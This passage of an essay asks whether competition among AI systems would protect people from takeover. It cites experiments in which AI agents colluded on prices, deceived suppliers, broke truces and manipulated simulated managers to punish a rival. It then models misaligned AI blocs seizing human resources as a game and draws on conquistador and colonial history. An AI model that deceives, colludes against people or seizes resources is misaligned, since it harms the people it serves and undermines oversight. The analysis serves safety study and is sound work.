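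AIs from several companies may be no safer than many copies of one. Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four firms run by cheap models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms run by GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the level that would maximize even a monopolist's profit. Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Only the market with one firm from each family was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

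Real markets also provide some evidence. Jun Yeong Lee cites research on German petrol stations, whose profit margins rose where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did.

AI agents that can talk to each other make deals, but they don't always keep them. In a July 2026 simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, three AIs ran vending machines on the same street and could email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell water for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight. When it matched Sol's price, Sol complained to the simulated managers and asked them to punish Opus. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 truces over all the runs, GPT two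 and Kimi one. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among these newer models in four games, though all three deceived their suppliers.

Sol's complaint somewhat supports the hope that AIs will report one another. But Sol had broken the agreement first, and it complained to get the management to hurt a competitor. People who relied on such reports would have to work out which AI was using them against a rival.

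Other experiments suggest that how readily AI agents work together depends heavily on the setting. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes a simulated market in which sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages and less when a regulator was watching. Jun Yeong Lee describes another experiment in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but telling the agents not to collude didn't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had similar tasks and worked together, but Anthropic found in August that agents have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived equals with their own goals.

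Price-fixing is weak evidence about a takeover, however, because sellers meet again in the next round. In Jun Yeong Lee's market, each firm earns 0.20 a round if all four charge the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 that round, but only 0.08 a round afterwards if the others return to competitive prices for good. The cut is worthwhile only if the firm values each round less than about 54% as much as the one before it. An AI that betrays its partners at the end of a takeover may leave them unable to retaliate, so it has less reason to stay loyal. Its partners should expect this and distrust it, but people may already have lost by then.

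### When competition makes things worse

When sellers fail to cooperate, each has to offer a better price, because sellers can't just take customers' money. AIs that could take what they wanted would have no need to offer people a better deal, so people would not benefit in the same way if those AIs failed to cooperate.

Suppose two blocs of misaligned AIs can each seize people's resources or refrain. If both refrain, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one seizes, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both seize, they fight over what they take and get 4 each.

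Each bloc does better by seizing, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 1 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival seizes too. So both seize, even without trust or an agreement. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, they end up better off than if both had held back, with 4 each instead of 1. If they could cooperate, they would presumably split the 10 without fighting and get 5 each. They lose 2 between them because they can't trust each other, but this doesn't help the people they have robbed.

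People can change this by changing the payoffs. The table shows what one bloc gets in the original game and in two variations.

| | Refrain while rival refrains | Seize while rival refrains | Refrain while rival seizes | Seize while rival seizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Deterrence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Alliance with people | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

In the second row, a bloc that seizes alone suffers retaliation that lowers its payoff by 9.5, perhaps because its rival attacks before the bloc grows too strong. Seizing alone is no longer better than refraining, so two blocs that expect each other to refrain will do so. This is the balance of power optimists have in mind, but it is precarious. If a bloc thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will seize, it does better by seizing too. If retaliation lowered the payoff by 19 instead, the bloc would refrain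 unless it put that chance above about 71%.

Even strong retaliation doesn't help if the blocs agree to seize together, because each then gets 4 instead of 1 and neither punishes the other. A penalty of more than 9 on every bloc that seized, whatever its rival did, would make refraining the better choice in every case. People couldn't rely on the AIs to impose this penalty, but they might be able to impose it themselves if they still controlled the electricity and the chip factories.

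In the third row, people and a bloc that refrains can together defeat a bloc that seizes, and people pay their ally 5 for its help. Each bloc now does better by refraining whatever its rival does, since it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival refrains and 5 instead of 4 if the rival seizes. But both blocs would still prefer a joint seizure, with 4 each, to peace, with 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the AIs, in which "cooperating" means robbing people together and "defecting" means defending them.

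Hotz's argument can work only if people are strong enough to be worth defending. In that case, AIs will protect people if they can't trust each other, but may not if they can exchange reliable proofs of what they will do. If people are weaker than that, it makes little difference to them whether the AIs can cooperate.

An alliance also becomes dangerous once it succeeds, because if people and their ally destroy the other bloc, nobody is left to stop the ally from seizing everything. People would do better to contain the losing bloc without destroying it, or to have several possible allies of similar strength. A single bloc whose goals people had good reason to trust would be far more valuable, because it would defend them even if it could gain more by robbing them.

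### Conquerors who fought each other

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the Spanish conquistadors were a precedent for AI takeover. They are a useful test of whether rivalry protects people because they fought each other during the conquest. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Hernán Cortés, with a force larger than Cortés's. Cortés left some of his men in the Aztec capital, defeated Narváez near the coast and recruited most of the defeated soldiers. The Aztecs fought back while the Spaniards were divided and drove Cortés out of the city, but he returned and took it the next year.

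In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro went to war over Cuzco. Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers killed Pizarro in 1541. Manco Inca, who had rebelled against the Spaniards and set up an independent state in the mountains, sheltered some of Almagro's defeated men, who then murdered him. The Spaniards' quarrels may have helped his state last longer, but it still fell in 1572.

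The conquerors were also better at playing their opponents off against each other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, describes how Cortés made allies of peoples who resented Aztec rule, and how Pizarro exploited an Inca civil war. AIs could similarly use the rivalry between America and China. Each government might accept an AI's help because it feared the other government more than it feared the AI.

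The partition of Africa looks even more like the seizure game. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* notes that European governments divided most of the continent by negotiation, though they distrusted one another. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory, with no African government taking part. Their rivalry often sped up the conquest, because each had a reason to claim land before the others did. They could also settle disputes by dividing African land between themselves. Britain and France came close to war at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, but then agreed on a border between their claims.

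Some weaker states did survive between rivals. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central river valley alone, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Siam remained independent, but it gave up Laos and, later, territory in Cambodia and Malaya. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from competing European suppliers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. It remained independent until Italy invaded again in 1935 and the other powers failed to stop the invasion.

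The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, balanced the French against the British in North America for much of the eighteenth century. Their position weakened badly after Britain won Canada in 1763, because they could no longer threaten to side with France. In terms of the game, Ethiopia ensured that seizing it would bring heavy losses, Siam benefited from its neighbours' fear of war with each other, and the Haudenosaunee lost much of their protection when one bloc defeated the other.

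These comparisons can overstate the danger or understate it. Writers looking for precedents remember the conquests that worked and overlook failures such as Narváez's later expedition into the interior of Florida, in which all but four of about 300 men died. Smallpox and other diseases also killed a huge share of the people whom Cortés and Pizarro were fighting, so we can't credit the conquests to strategy alone. But the human conquerors wanted workers and taxpayers, which gave them a reason to keep most people alive. Self-sufficient AIs wouldn't have that reason.

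The greatest difference is that the Aztecs didn't build Cortés. They couldn't read his letters, cut off his supplies from Spain or replace him with a more obedient captain. People can do something like all three to AIs that run in their data centres. Early on, people might therefore be more like the Spanish crown than the Aztecs, since the crown had to control ambitious men on the other side of an ocean.

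The crown did lose control of Peru for a while, when Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled in the 1540s. The crown sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with almost no troops but the power to pardon rebels and cancel the laws they hated most. So many of Gonzalo's followers changed sides that his army collapsed in 1548 with hardly a fight. People might divide a group of rebellious AIs the same way if they could still offer something the AIs wanted and the AIs trusted them to deliver it. The Incas had no comparable offer to make, and Gasca's success did nothing for them.
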